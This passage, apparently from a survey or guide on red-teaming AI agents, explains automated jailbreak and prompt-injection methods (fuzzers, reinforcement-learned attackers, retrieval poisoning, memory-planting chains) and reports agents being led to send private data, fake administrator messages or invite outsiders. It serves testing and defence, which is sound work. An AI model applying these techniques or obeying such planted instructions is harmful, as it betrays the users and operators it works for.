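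Single-turn attack methods sometimes outperform multi-turn ones. In He, Wen and colleagues' tests on three open models, the single-turn method AutoDAN-Turbo averaged 40.9%, while the multi-turn method Crescendo averaged 28.7%. AutoDAN-Turbo also outperformed Crescendo on two of PLAGUE's five targets, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3.

A conversation can help an attacker in several ways. The target's earlier replies remain in its context and may make the next request seem normal, an effect called build-up. The attacker can also learn from what the target refuses. Each new message also gives the attacker another try, which may succeed by luck.

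*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tests attacks that cannot build up over several turns, because the target starts every round with no memory of the previous ones. In each of the 21 scenarios, the target does a task such as listing the action items from a meeting or checking a supplier's email, and the attacker controls part of the text. The attacker keeps its own earlier texts, the target's replies and the scoring results from round to round. This setup resembles an office assistant that opens every email in a new session, except that a real sender would rarely see all of the assistant's output. The target has no tools, so a successful attack produces a forbidden answer but no real action.

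Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as attacker and as target, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. The table shows the share of contests that the attacker had won by each round.

| Rounds counted | Opus 4.6 as target | GPT-5.4 as target | Gemini 2.5 Pro as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

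A tester who counted only the first round would have reported almost no weakness. Since the targets remembered nothing, the whole increase came from learning and extra tries. Jain and colleagues separated these two effects in three of the scenarios. With 15 tries per contest, attackers won 13 of 36 contests when they could see their earlier tries and none of 36 when they couldn't. Learning therefore mattered much more than extra tries alone, although zero wins in 36 is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%.

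The researchers also tested targets with memory. With the attacker's instructions unchanged, its wins fell from 31 of 54 contests to 17. Memory may help a target recognise a repeated attack, but the drop may also reflect the instructions, which told the attacker to expect a new session each time. When the instructions instead described a continuing conversation, the attacker won eight of 54 contests against targets with memory and two of 54 against targets without it. This difference may mean that attacks build up somewhat over a conversation, but the numbers are too small to be sure. In Belaire and colleagues' experiments, none of the seven rival methods did better against GPT-5.4-mini when the model could see the whole conversation, and most did worse.

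Russinovich and colleagues provide more direct evidence that build-up exists. They took a Crescendo conversation of three questions and measured how likely LLaMA-2 70B was to begin its final answer with a word that signals compliance. The probability was 99.9% after both earlier questions but 17.3% when they left out the first. The attacker gained no extra attempts, so the difference came from the context. This was only one conversation with a model from 2023.

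In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to detect harmful answers from the internal activations of Llama 3 8B and a version of it hardened against jailbreaks. They then applied the classifiers to the final answers of five successful Crescendo conversations. When they included more of the earlier turns, the classifiers generally rated less of the same answer as harmful. Pasting the whole conversation into one message had almost the same effect. The effect therefore seems to depend on the text in the context, whether or not it arrived over several turns. A long planted document might affect the office assistant similarly, but its author would have to invent the assistant's side of the conversation.

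### Comparing attacks at equal numbers of target calls

To compare planners fairly, a tester should give each the same goals, target, attacker model, test for success and number of target calls. A call is one message to the target and its reply, and it counts even if the attacker later deletes it by backtracking.

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) showed how much these conditions matter by comparing five multi-turn attacks under two budgets. The generous budget followed each attack's original settings, with up to 50 calls. The strict one allowed ten calls, at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Against GPT-4o, ActorBreaker's success rate fell from 64.8% under the generous budget to 30.8% under the strict one, while Crescendo's rose from 74.2% to 79.3%. Crescendo ranked fourth of the five on GPT-4o under the generous budget, when each attack used its own judge, and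 first under the strict budget, when three judges had to agree.

Zhang and colleagues also compared an attacker that followed a new written strategy on each run with one that repeated Crescendo's single strategy with some randomness in its wording. After enough runs, the two had similar success rates. An apparent gain from a larger set of strategies may therefore come partly from the extra runs that the set requires.

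Their study compared only multi-turn attacks with each other. To find out whether conversation itself helps against the office assistant, a tester could give one attacker model 60 calls per goal under each of three conditions:

| Condition | Use of the 60 calls | What the attacker remembers | What the assistant remembers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent messages | 60 single messages | Nothing | Nothing |
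| Adaptive messages | 60 single messages | All earlier messages and replies | Nothing |
| Conversations | 12 conversations of five messages | All earlier messages and replies | The current conversation |

The difference between the first two conditions measures what the attacker gains by learning, and the difference between the last two measures the net effect of the assistant's memory. That memory may help the attacker build up to the goal gradually, or it may help the assistant notice the attack. In the first condition, the tester should count a goal as reached if any of the 60 messages succeeds. Otherwise the comparison would favor the conversations because they include more tries.

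Attacks that make the same number of calls to the target can use different amounts of compute. PLAGUE also calls its attacker model to write the plan, and later turns use more compute because the target processes a longer conversation. A tester should report the compute used for planning and for longer conversations separately.

Using several attacker models raises the same budget question. Jain and colleagues found that three attackers together produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, but they used three times as many contests. The best attacker might have found some of the extra inputs if it had run as many contests as all three combined.

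Replaying a saved attack takes far fewer calls than searching for a new one, but the attack may not work on another model. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful sequences, which worked in 67.2% of trials on the original target and 11.8% on the other two. Developers can therefore use saved conversations to check whether a known weakness remains, but they need a new search when they change the assistant's model.

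## Searching for injections that work in documents and tool outputs

Someone who plants text in a document usually can't revise it once the assistant starts reading, whereas an attacker in a conversation can adjust each message to the last reply. The planted text therefore has to work whatever the user requests. A tester can look for such text in advance by running the target many times with different versions in the same place.

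### The search at a single injection point

Suppose the tester has chosen the description field of a calendar entry. The search starts from four things:

- A user task, such as reviewing the day's meetings.
- A slot, which is the field where the attacker can write.
- An attacker's goal, such as getting the assistant to email a private file to a stranger.
- Feedback, which is whatever the tester can observe after each attempt.

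Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, treat this as a search for the text with the highest expected reward:

maximise E[r(M(u, d ⊕ p), g)]

Here M is the target, u is the user's task, d is the content the target reads, p is the planted text and g is the attacker's goal. The symbol ⊕ means inserting p into d. The reward r is 1 if the target's response achieves the goal and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward is the ASR by attempt.

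Most methods follow the loop of proposing, running, judging and revising described earlier. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) presents a general version with a selection step, in which the program keeps the candidates that seem most promising. The program then changes how it produces new candidates, for example by adding the best ones to a pool or by training the attacker model.

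The methods differ mainly in the feedback they use. An outside attacker may learn only whether the stolen file arrived, while the assistant's developer can also see every tool call and the full record of the run.

In *Learning to Inject* (2026), Chen, Zhang and Tramer explain why searching for injections is harder than searching for jailbreaks. A jailbreak only has to make the model generally compliant, and a search can measure partial progress toward that. An injection has to produce a specific tool call with the correct parameters, and a more compliant model won't necessarily make that call. Randomly chosen texts almost never succeed, so nearly every attempt scores zero. Their method, AutoInject, compares candidates with each other to get a more informative score. It succeeded 21.88% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injections, while attacks from fixed templates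 failed completely.

Most search methods also need someone to specify where the injection goes. *AgentXploit* (2026) describes a tool that looks for the injection point in the application's code and then attacks it. On the paper's own benchmark, the tool succeeded at both steps in 59.3% of cases, compared with 38.4% for OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

### When the text must first be retrieved

An assistant that lists today's meetings will read every entry for the day. But if it searches thousands of shared documents and reads only the top five results, a planted document has no effect unless the search returns it. The probability of success is then a product:

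P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(goal achieved | retrieved)

*PoisonedRAG*, by Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), describes an early attack on systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. The attack divides the planted text into two parts. The first resembles the expected question, so that the search returns the text, and the second leads the model to the attacker's chosen answer.

Many tests put the text directly into the context, so they measure only the second probability. On three datasets of questions with retrieved passages, PISmith's attacks succeeded in 88% to 97% of attempts against Meta-SecAlign-8B, but the planted text was always among the passages. If a real search returned it for only one question in ten, the overall rate would be below 10%.

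Retrieval depends on the user's request, so a tester should try many different requests and record how often each one retrieves the planted document. Repeating the same request adds little, because a search usually returns the same results each time. When an attack rarely works, a developer also needs to know whether the assistant resists the injected text or the search rarely retrieves the document. An assistant that resists the text may also resist it in other sources, but if the document ranks too low in the search, an attacker may only need to change its title.

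### Fuzzing with a tree of seeds

Fuzzing is an established way to test software, in which a program randomly changes sample inputs, called seeds, and runs the software on them to see what fails. *AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to indirect injections. The tool, earlier called AgentFuzzer, needs no feedback except whether each attack succeeded.

AgentVigil starts with attack templates that have blanks for details such as the user's task and the attacker's goal. In each round, a helper model makes a new template from an existing one by shortening it, expanding it, rephrasing it, combining it with another, or writing a new one in a similar style. AgentVigil then tests the new template on a sample of scenarios. The template's score combines the share of scenarios in which it succeeds with a bonus for succeeding in any where earlier templates failed, so a template that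 rarely works can still score well.

The program records which seed each new one came from, so the seeds form a tree. To choose the next seed to change, it uses a standard formula called UCB1, which has this general form:

priority = score + c · √(ln N / n)

N is the total number of choices so far, n is how often the program has chosen this seed or its descendants, and c sets the weight of exploration. Suppose N is 100 and c is 0.5. A seed that scores 0.5 after 20 choices has a priority of 0.74, while one that scores 0.3 after two choices has a priority of 1.06. The program picks the second seed because it has few results for that seed.

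Wang and colleagues ran AgentVigil on 142 AgentDojo scenarios against a target that used o3-mini. AgentDojo's own handwritten attacks succeeded in 38% of the scenarios. AgentVigil's starting templates succeeded in 63%, and ten rounds of fuzzing raised this to 71%, so about three quarters of the improvement came from better templates and the rest from fuzzing. When they started fuzzing from AgentDojo's attacks instead, the results stopped improving after about four rounds.

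The five best seeds together broke 65% of another 173 scenarios, but they didn't transfer well to every model. On the same scenarios, they broke 19% with GPT-4o and 4% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was worse than the handwritten attacks. All of these models are now old, but the result still shows that a fuzzer can adapt its attacks to one model in ways that make them work less well on others.

### Feedback from the sequence of tool calls

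A search that records only whether each attack succeeded can't distinguish an attack the target ignored from one that almost worked. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gets more information by recording which tools the target calls and in what order.

Conventional fuzzers often keep an input if it makes the program run a new branch of its code. This works poorly for agents because the language model makes most of the decisions, and the surrounding program may run the same code for a harmless tool call and a harmful one. VeriGrey instead keeps a planted text if it leads to a new sequence of tool calls.

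Suppose the first text in the calendar entry has no effect, and the office assistant lists the events and replies. A second text makes it list the events, search the inbox and then reply. Both attacks fail because the assistant sends no email, but the second has diverted it from the user's task. VeriGrey would keep the second text and create one extra variant of it for the new tool, one for the new transition between tools and one for the new overall sequence.

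VeriGrey also changes how the attacker model writes injections. The model receives the failed injection, the resulting tool calls and a guess at the user's task. It then rewrites the injection so that the attacker's goal appears to be a necessary step in that task. The researchers call this technique context bridging.

On AgentDojo, VeriGrey ran the target up to 100 times per user task and counted the share of the attacker's goals it achieved at least once. With GPT-4.1 as the target's model, it achieved 70.7%, compared with 37.7% for a simpler fuzzer. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 47.4% and 36.8%. The researchers built the simpler fuzzer themselves, based on AgentVigil, because AgentVigil's code was not public. Their version mutated every seed once and had no scoring, so its results are weak evidence of how AgentVigil itself would perform.

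Context bridging contributed more than the tool feedback. Removing context bridging lowered VeriGrey's success rate with GPT-4.1 to 44.0%, while removing the feedback lowered it to 59.6%. The feedback mattered most for the hardest goals, where removing it cut the success rate from 43.3% to 21.6%. These goals usually take more steps, so there is more partial progress to detect.

Tests on Google's coding agent Gemini CLI show how such progress helps. VeriGrey achieved nine of ten harmful goals, and the simpler fuzzer achieved six. When the goal was to extract the user's private login keys, the agent twice accepted the planted instructions but failed to carry them out. Each attempt used a new command, and one eventually worked.

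Zhang and colleagues also tested ten malicious skills (add-ons) from the public registry of OpenClaw, a personal assistant. Only one caused harmful behaviour in its original form. VeriGrey then had up to 20 runs to modify each skill, after which nine caused harmful behaviour with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.2.

VeriGrey needs access to the log of tool calls, which the developer has but an outside tester may not. Its feedback also can't guide a search for text that corrupts the assistant's summary but leaves its tool calls unchanged.

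### Training an attacker on the target's responses

The two fuzzers change the text but not the attacker model. Reinforcement learning trains the attacker model itself, which can then write an attack for a new scenario without searching again. This training takes many attempts. *Heads of Security* (2026), which tests a new defence, trained each attacker for 1,240 steps with 80 candidate attacks per step, about 99,000 candidates in total.

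The main obstacle is again that too few attacks succeed. GRPO, the training method described earlier for conversations, compares each candidate's score with its group's average. If all eight candidates in a group fail, their scores all equal the average, and the attacker learns nothing from them. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found that basic GRPO reached a success rate of about 60% against Llama 3.1 8B but stayed near zero against models with defences. Training on an easy model first didn't help, because the attacker became too specialised to succeed on a harder one.

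RL-Hammer trains the attacker against an easy target and a robust one at the same time. A candidate earns a reward of 1 if it works on both, α if it works only on the robust target, 1 − α if it works only on the easy one, and 0 if it fails on both, where α is a constant between 0 and 1. The easy target provides rewards from the start, and some texts that work on it also work on the robust target. RL-Hammer also drops the usual KL penalty, which would keep the attacker close to the original model.

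On held-out cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of injections in tool outputs, RL-Hammer succeeded against GPT-4o 98% of the time and against GPT-5 72% of the time. The untrained attacker scored 0% on both. InjecAgent tests a single decision by the target, so it is easier than AgentDojo, where an attack may need several correct tool calls.

PISmith trains against the robust target alone and addresses two problems that arise when successes are rare. The attacker tends to repeat the few texts that have worked, so its output becomes uniform and it stops exploring. PISmith counters this with a bonus for varied output. The bonus applies only when variety has fallen too low, and it is larger when the success rate is low. The other problem is that the many failures outweigh the few successes in training. PISmith therefore multiplies the credit for each success by:

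γ = 1 + (γ_max − 1) · (τ − r̄) / τ

Here r̄ is the share of successes in the group, and γ_max is the largest multiplier. The formula applies when r̄ is below the threshold τ; above τ, the multiplier is 1. With γ_max at 5 and τ at 0.5, a single success among eight candidates counts four times as much as usual.

PISmith succeeded in 87% of attempts against Meta-SecAlign-8B on average across 13 datasets, compared with 48% for RL-Hammer and 5% for basic GRPO. PISmith's rate fell to 9% without the variety bonus and to 57% without the extra credit for successes.

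The range of training tasks also mattered. An attacker trained only on AgentDojo's office workspace broke 38% of all AgentDojo scenarios within ten attempts against a target using GPT-5-nano. Adding software-development tasks from AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, to the training raised this to 75%. The first result was low largely because the attacker's training was narrow, but a tester could easily have concluded that the target was robust.

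### Starting with easier targets

Against the most robust models, an untrained attacker may find no successes at all, and PISmith's adjustments then have nothing to amplify. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, calculate how often a group of K candidates contains both a success and a failure, which is what GRPO needs to learn:

P(useful group) = 1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

When each candidate's chance of success, s, is 20%, 83% of groups of eight are useful, but when s is 0.1%, fewer than 1% are.

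The researchers solve this by training one attacker against a sequence of increasingly robust targets. Before each stage, they check that the current attacker succeeds at least occasionally against the next target. They trained on AgentDyn's software-development tasks and tested on all 560 of its injection cases, which also cover shopping and daily life. The table shows the share of cases in which each attacker succeeded within ten attempts (ASR@10).

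| Training targets, in order | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Final target only (PISmith) | 0% | 0% |
| Easy and final targets together (RL-Hammer) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, then Luna | 1.4% | Not reported |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna | 87.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5-nano, then Terra | Not reported | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra | 93.8% | 45.0% |

The attacker's success depended almost entirely on the choice of intermediate targets. GPT-4o-mini was too weak to prepare the attacker for Luna, and GPT-5-nano alone did not prepare it for Terra.

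The overall rate for Terra includes the kind of task used in training, on which the attacker broke 58.3% of cases. It broke 45.0% of the daily-life cases and 31.7% of the shopping cases. On AgentDojo's office workspace, the closest match to the office assistant, the attacker broke 17.7% of cases without further training.

The same attacker worked on six models it had never trained against. It did best against DeepSeek V4 Flash, with a success rate of 95.4%, and worst against Gemini 3.6 Flash, with 21.8%. A tester can also use it as a starting point for a new target. Further training against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 raised its success rate on that model from 35.5% to 82.3%.

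### GPT-Red

OpenAI's GPT-Red is a trained attacker that also runs a search during each test. It writes an attack in a file and submits the file to a tool, which puts the attack in the slot, runs the target and returns a record of the run with comments from judge models. The tool often also returns the probabilities that the target assigned to its tokens. GPT-Red can then edit the file and try again. It also has a terminal, so it can write programs that test many versions at once. In one example, it tested five versions of an attack five times each and submitted one that had worked every time.

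Wallace and colleagues started with GPT-5.5 and trained it by self-play, in which the attacker and its targets learn from each other. Each round has six steps:

1. The program picks a task, a target model, a slot and an attacker's goal.
2. GPT-Red experiments with the query tool and submits a final attack.
3. Automatic checks decide whether a real attacker could have made that change. If not, GPT-Red gets no reward.
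4. The program inserts the attack and runs the target from that point.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the target earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
6. Training updates both models.

The target can't earn its full reward by refusing everything, because it also has to finish the task. As targets improve, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find new ones. Training against many targets also made GPT-Red look for each target's weaknesses, whereas attackers trained against a single target tended to settle on a narrow set of attacks. The training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models.

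The checks in the third step prevent GPT-Red from winning by changing things that no outsider controls. It may edit one tool response or a small set of ordinary files, but not privileged files such as the user's standing instructions to a coding agent. A calendar attack might change an event's description, for example, but not how the calendar tool works. Programs and language models check that each attack stays within these limits, and sometimes also check its length and format. GPT-Red still has more information than most real attackers, because it usually sees the user's latest message and can watch how the target responds.

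According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios from the IPI Arena competition with GPT-5.1 as the target, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13%. GPT-5.5, which did not have GPT-Red's special training, did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack and much better when it could use the query tool, so part of GPT-Red's advantage came from being able to test its attacks first. The scenarios also fixed the injection slot and the goal in advance. Wallace and colleagues note that people may still find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

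GPT-Red needed less exact knowledge of its target in a test on a live system. The target was an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and GPT-Red received a description of it and a simulation for practice. It then achieved all three of its goals on the real machine: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordering a new item worth over $100 to sell at that same price, and cancelling another customer's order. To change the price, it added false metadata that made its message appear to come from an administrator.

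### What GPT-Red's results say about GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. To test whether the resistance generalised, it trained on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested on the stronger half, and it also kept some types of task out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and up to 89%. GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts. The model also resisted 95.9% of a set of attacks that imitate its own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports no loss of general capability.

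The attacker from *Climbing the Hill* was far more successful against other versions of GPT-5.6. Although it started from a model with only 4 billion parameters, it succeeded in 18.3% of single attempts against Terra and 69.6% against Luna. These rates aren't directly comparable with GPT-Red's because the studies used different scenarios, and Yin and colleagues set the targets to medium reasoning effort while OpenAI used roughly high effort. GPT-5.6 had also already learned from GPT-Red's attacks, whereas Yin and colleagues trained their attacker against the finished models. GPT-Red's low success rate is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red, but weaker evidence that it resists an attacker trained later.

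Wallace and colleagues also state that GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks, multimodal attacks and jailbreaks. A low success rate in those areas would therefore be weaker evidence that the target is robust than a low rate on text injections.

### Why fixed sets of attacks mislead

Developers often test a defence by replaying a published set of attacks. Those attacks worked on earlier models, and a developer can block them without stopping new ones. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and injections, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They chose an attack suited to each defence, using gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, search with a language model, or people in a competition with over 500 participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The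 researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they weren't exploiting errors in the scoring.

One of these defences, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose sight of it. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the defences of this kind that Nasr and colleagues tested, but their adaptive search succeeded over 95% of the time against sandwiching. The two fuzzing studies tested the same idea:

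| Attack | Target's model | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentVigil, attacks found before adding the defence | o3-mini | 71% | 12% |
| Simple fuzzer, searching against the defence | GPT-4.1 | 41.2% | 17.4% |
| VeriGrey, searching against the defence | GPT-4.1 | 69.7% | 65.2% |

The studies measured success differently, so figures are comparable only within a row, except that the two GPT-4.1 rows can be compared with each other. A developer who replayed AgentVigil's saved attacks would have concluded that the defence works well, while one who used VeriGrey would have seen little benefit. VeriGrey and the adaptive search both produced attacks that present the attacker's goal as a step in the user's task, and reminding the model of that task does little to stop them.

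A fixed attack can also hide a difference between two models. In an example from *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), a web page contains an injection meant to make an agent transfer $500. The benchmark's original injection failed on both the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B and a version trained to resist injections. After 20 rounds of training, RL-Hammer found one that worked on the ordinary model but still failed on the hardened one.

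Adaptive tests can overstate how easily a real attacker would succeed. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of compute because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all. Someone attacking the office assistant couldn't send it 99,000 trial invitations unnoticed. But they could train an attacker against another model and use the result on the assistant, and the transfer results in *Climbing the Hill* suggest that this would sometimes work.

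An adaptive search can also fail because the attacker is too weak. PISmith and RL-Hammer both scored zero against GPT-5.6-Terra, but other attacks succeeded on 45% of the same cases. A report of a failed search should therefore state the attacker, the targets it trained on and the number of attempts it made.

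## Chaining attacks across tools, memory, sessions and agents

Most of the attacks covered so far used one planted text to produce one harmful tool call. An attack can also work as a chain, in which each step makes the next one possible. The attacker's text changes the assistant's plan, and the new plan leads to a tool call. The output of that call enters the context and can influence later calls. If the assistant saves a memory, edits a document or sends an email, the attacker's influence can also reach a later conversation or someone else's assistant.

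### Measuring each stage of a chain

Suppose an attacker uses a calendar entry to plant a false memory in the office assistant, hoping the memory will later make the assistant email private information to a stranger. A tester runs the whole chain 100 times and records how far each run gets.

| Stage | Runs that complete it | Probability, given the previous stage | Overall success if this stage never failed |
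|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads the calendar entry | 90 of 100 | 0.9 | 10% |
| The entry changes the assistant's plan | 36 of 90 | 0.4 | 22.5% |
| The assistant saves the false memory | 18 of 36 | 0.5 | 18% |
| In a later session, the memory leads the assistant to send the email | 9 of 18 | 0.5 | 18% |

The tester can infer a change of plan from the assistant's written reasoning, if that is visible, or from tool calls that the user's task doesn't need. Each probability counts only the runs that completed the stage before, so the chance that the whole chain works is their product:

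P(success) = 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.09

The last column shows where more work could help the attack most. Placing the text better could raise the overall rate from 9% to at most 10%, while better wording could raise it to 22.5%, so the tester should work on the wording. A developer can use the same table to choose a defence. Halving the probability of any stage halves the overall rate, so the developer can pick whichever stage is easiest to control, for example by asking the user to confirm every new memory.

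Changing one stage can affect the others, so the tester has to rerun the whole chain after a change. For example, more forceful wording might change the plan more often but also make the assistant more likely to refuse to save the memory.

The later stages also have less data. The final 0.5 comes from only 18 runs, and the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. To measure it better, the tester can take a memory that the assistant really saved and load it into 100 new sessions, without repeating the earlier stages. Stage records are also useful when the whole chain fails. Ten complete runs of this attack would have a 39% chance of producing no success, but their stage records would probably still show that the assistant reads the entry and sometimes acts on it.

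### How ASPIRE chooses its tests

ASPIRE, the red-teaming system from Google researchers, uses stage records like these to decide what to test next. It chooses both the user task and the attacker's goal, whereas the search methods in the previous section mostly started with these fixed.

Each test begins as a skeleton with three parts:

z = (C, M, E)

C is the consequence, M is the injection method and E is the environment where the attacker's text goes. For the office assistant, a skeleton might combine an unauthorised email (C), a disguise as an unfinished task (M) and the calendar (E). The skeleton contains no attack text, so ASPIRE can compare many ideas before working on their wording.

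ASPIRE keeps its evidence in its behaviour graph, the map of paths from sources to actions that it drew from the target's specification. Each link along a path, such as the one from the model's planning to an action tool, has a status based on the tests so far:

- Untested: no test has tried the link.
- Supported: test records show the attacker's influence passing along it.
- Blocked: something stops the influence, such as a confirmation step.
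- Conditional: the influence passes only in some circumstances.
- Saturated: ASPIRE has tested the link so thoroughly that another test would add little.

Two language-model components, called experts, read a summary of the graph and propose skeletons. The Explore expert looks for consequences that ASPIRE has not yet achieved and for environments with few tests. The Exploit expert starts from attacks that have worked and checks whether they also work from another source or with another method. It is instructed not to repeat a successful combination, because a second success would raise the ASR without revealing anything new.

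A separate component, the realizer, turns each skeleton into a full test:

x = (C, M, E, T, P)

The realizer writes the user's request, T, so that the target will read the right source, and writes the planted text, P, to carry out the chosen method. T must look harmless and must not mention the attack.

After the run, fixed rules check whether the consequence really occurred, and a language model works out where a failed test stopped. ASPIRE's instructions link each kind of failure to a different next step:

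| Where the run stopped | Usual next step |
|---|---|
| The target never read the planted text | Try another path, or a request that leads to the source |
| The target read the text but ignored it | Keep the path and change the user's request |
| The target planned the action but didn't take it | Change the request so that it authorises finishing the task |
| The target called the tool with invented details, such as a false order number | Keep the source and use real details from the application |
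| The target repeatedly refused after reading the text | Move to another source |

ASPIRE also carries lessons from one run to the next in a strategy memory, which is separate from any memory the target has. It stores decisions that changed the course of a search, but no attack texts, because those often fail on a different target. Each lesson records the kind of decision, whether the experience was good or bad, when it applies, what happened and what to do next. One lesson is to avoid trying new methods on a source after the target has refused there, since all 23 such attempts in the Slack environment failed. If evidence from the current target contradicts a lesson, ASPIRE can weaken or ignore it.

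### ASPIRE's results

In the experiments, each run had eight rounds, and each expert could propose up to eight skeletons per round, giving up to 16 tests per round and 128 per run. The main target was a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls in a single loop. Both the attacker and the target used Gemini 3.7 Flash.

ASPIRE's success rates in AgentDojo's four environments ranged from 35.4% in the office workspace to 75.3% in the bank, with a simple average of 52.4%. On AgentDyn, the average was 37.8%. Three other attacker models averaged between 23.9% and 26.5% on AgentDojo, so the result depends heavily on the attacker model.

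He and colleagues count one unique vulnerability for each combination of consequence, method and environment that worked at least once. They tested each expert alone. The vulnerability counts in this table combine AgentDojo and AgentDyn.

| Version | ASR by attempt | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Explore expert only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Exploit expert only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Both experts | 52.4% | 96 |

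When each was used alone, the Exploit expert had a higher ASR than the Explore expert but found less than a third as many vulnerabilities, because it could follow up only the candidates from the initial analysis. A tester who compared the two by ASR would therefore have chosen the one that found fewer vulnerabilities.

Replacing both experts with one general-purpose model lowered the ASR on AgentDojo from 52.4% to 34.7%, and removing the strategy memory lowered it to 45.0%. Without the behaviour graph, the ASR was 0% in all seven environments of the two benchmarks. He and colleagues conclude that a language model can't find multi-step attacks without such a graph. But the experts are instructed to choose from candidates and paths that the graph supplies, so removing it may have disabled the search. Replacing the graph with a plain list of tools and sources would show more clearly how much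 its structure and evidence contribute.

Long attack chains remained difficult for ASPIRE. Its successful attacks used 25 of the 27 action tools in AgentDojo but only 27 of the 63 in AgentDyn. He et al. attribute the difference to the many AgentDyn actions that need several earlier steps.

### Why the other attackers scored near zero

He and colleagues ran three other attackers against the same targets. These were VeriGrey, AgentXploit and a general-purpose agent that could probe the target freely, and none succeeded in more than 0.7% of its tests. The researchers conclude that improving the attack text for a fixed scenario is no longer enough against current models.

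The comparison is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it appears from the numbers, because the attackers had different tasks. The other attackers were given fixed user tasks and could change only the planted text. ASPIRE also chose the user's request and the consequence, and it could abandon a consequence that proved too hard to achieve.

The request matters because it can give the target permission to act. In some cases, ASPIRE's instructions require a request that tells the target to decide or do something, and forbid one that only asks for a summary. For purchases, refunds and certain changes to code repositories, the request must authorise that kind of action. In one Slack test, the user asked the agent to check the active channels for pending onboarding records and complete the remaining tasks. The attacker had put a fake onboarding record in a channel's title, and the agent invited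 an outsider to the workspace.

Users do make open-ended requests like this, so the weakness is real. But a user who asks how many appointments there are today gives an attacker much less opportunity. The 52.4% success rate therefore applies to situations that ASPIRE selected, and the rate across a typical day's requests could be far lower.

VeriGrey did work on an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, where He and colleagues reported a 67.8% success rate on AgentDojo. But they counted a goal as achieved if any of many runs succeeded, while the near-zero rates are based on individual tests, so the drop from 67.8% to 0.7% overstates how much the newer model improved.

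A fairer experiment would give VeriGrey the requests and consequences that ASPIRE chose, and would also run ASPIRE on AgentDojo's fixed tasks. If VeriGrey then did nearly as well as ASPIRE, ASPIRE's advantage would come mainly from its choice of situations. For the office assistant, a tester can report one rate for requests that only ask for information, such as a summary of the day, and another for requests to handle any follow-ups.

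The same problem affects ASPIRE's tests of defences. The strongest of three defences, a detector called PI-Guard, lowered the ASR on AgentDojo from 52.4% to 42.0%. With Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, the ASR in the office workspace rose from 35.4% to 47.7%. ASPIRE chooses new tests in response to each refusal, so the rates with and without a defence come from different sets of tests. Developers should also replay the same tests with and without a defence to find out what it blocks.

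### Working backwards from dangerous tools

ASPIRE draws its first paths from descriptions of the tools. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) also uses the tools' source code and starts from the tools that could do the most damage.

In the main example, a user asks an agent to find a fix for a software bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step is reasonable for the task, but together they let a stranger's file run on the user's computer. Testing each tool alone would miss the problem, because the danger comes from passing the file from one tool to the next.

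One tool can affect another in two ways. In a direct dependency, the second tool uses the first one's output, as when a search returns a URL and a download tool opens it. In an indirect dependency, the first tool writes to storage, such as a file or database, that the second one reads later.

ChainFuzzer tests these chains in four steps:

1. It searches each tool's code for functions that could do serious damage, such as running commands, contacting other computers or querying a database. It keeps a tool only if the tool's input can influence one of those functions.
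2. It works backwards from each of these tools to find others that could supply the input. A language model then discards any chain that no realistic task would use.
3. It writes a user request meant to make the agent follow the chain. If the agent takes a different route, a language model compares the intended and actual tool calls and repairs the request. ChainFuzzer accepts a request after it works five times in a row.
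4. It places an attack in the user's message or in outside content that the first tool reads. If the agent's model refuses, ChainFuzzer changes the form of the attack and tries again.

Working backwards saves a lot of effort. Even the office assistant, with five access tools and four action tools, has 729 possible sequences of three calls, and most of them serve no purpose.

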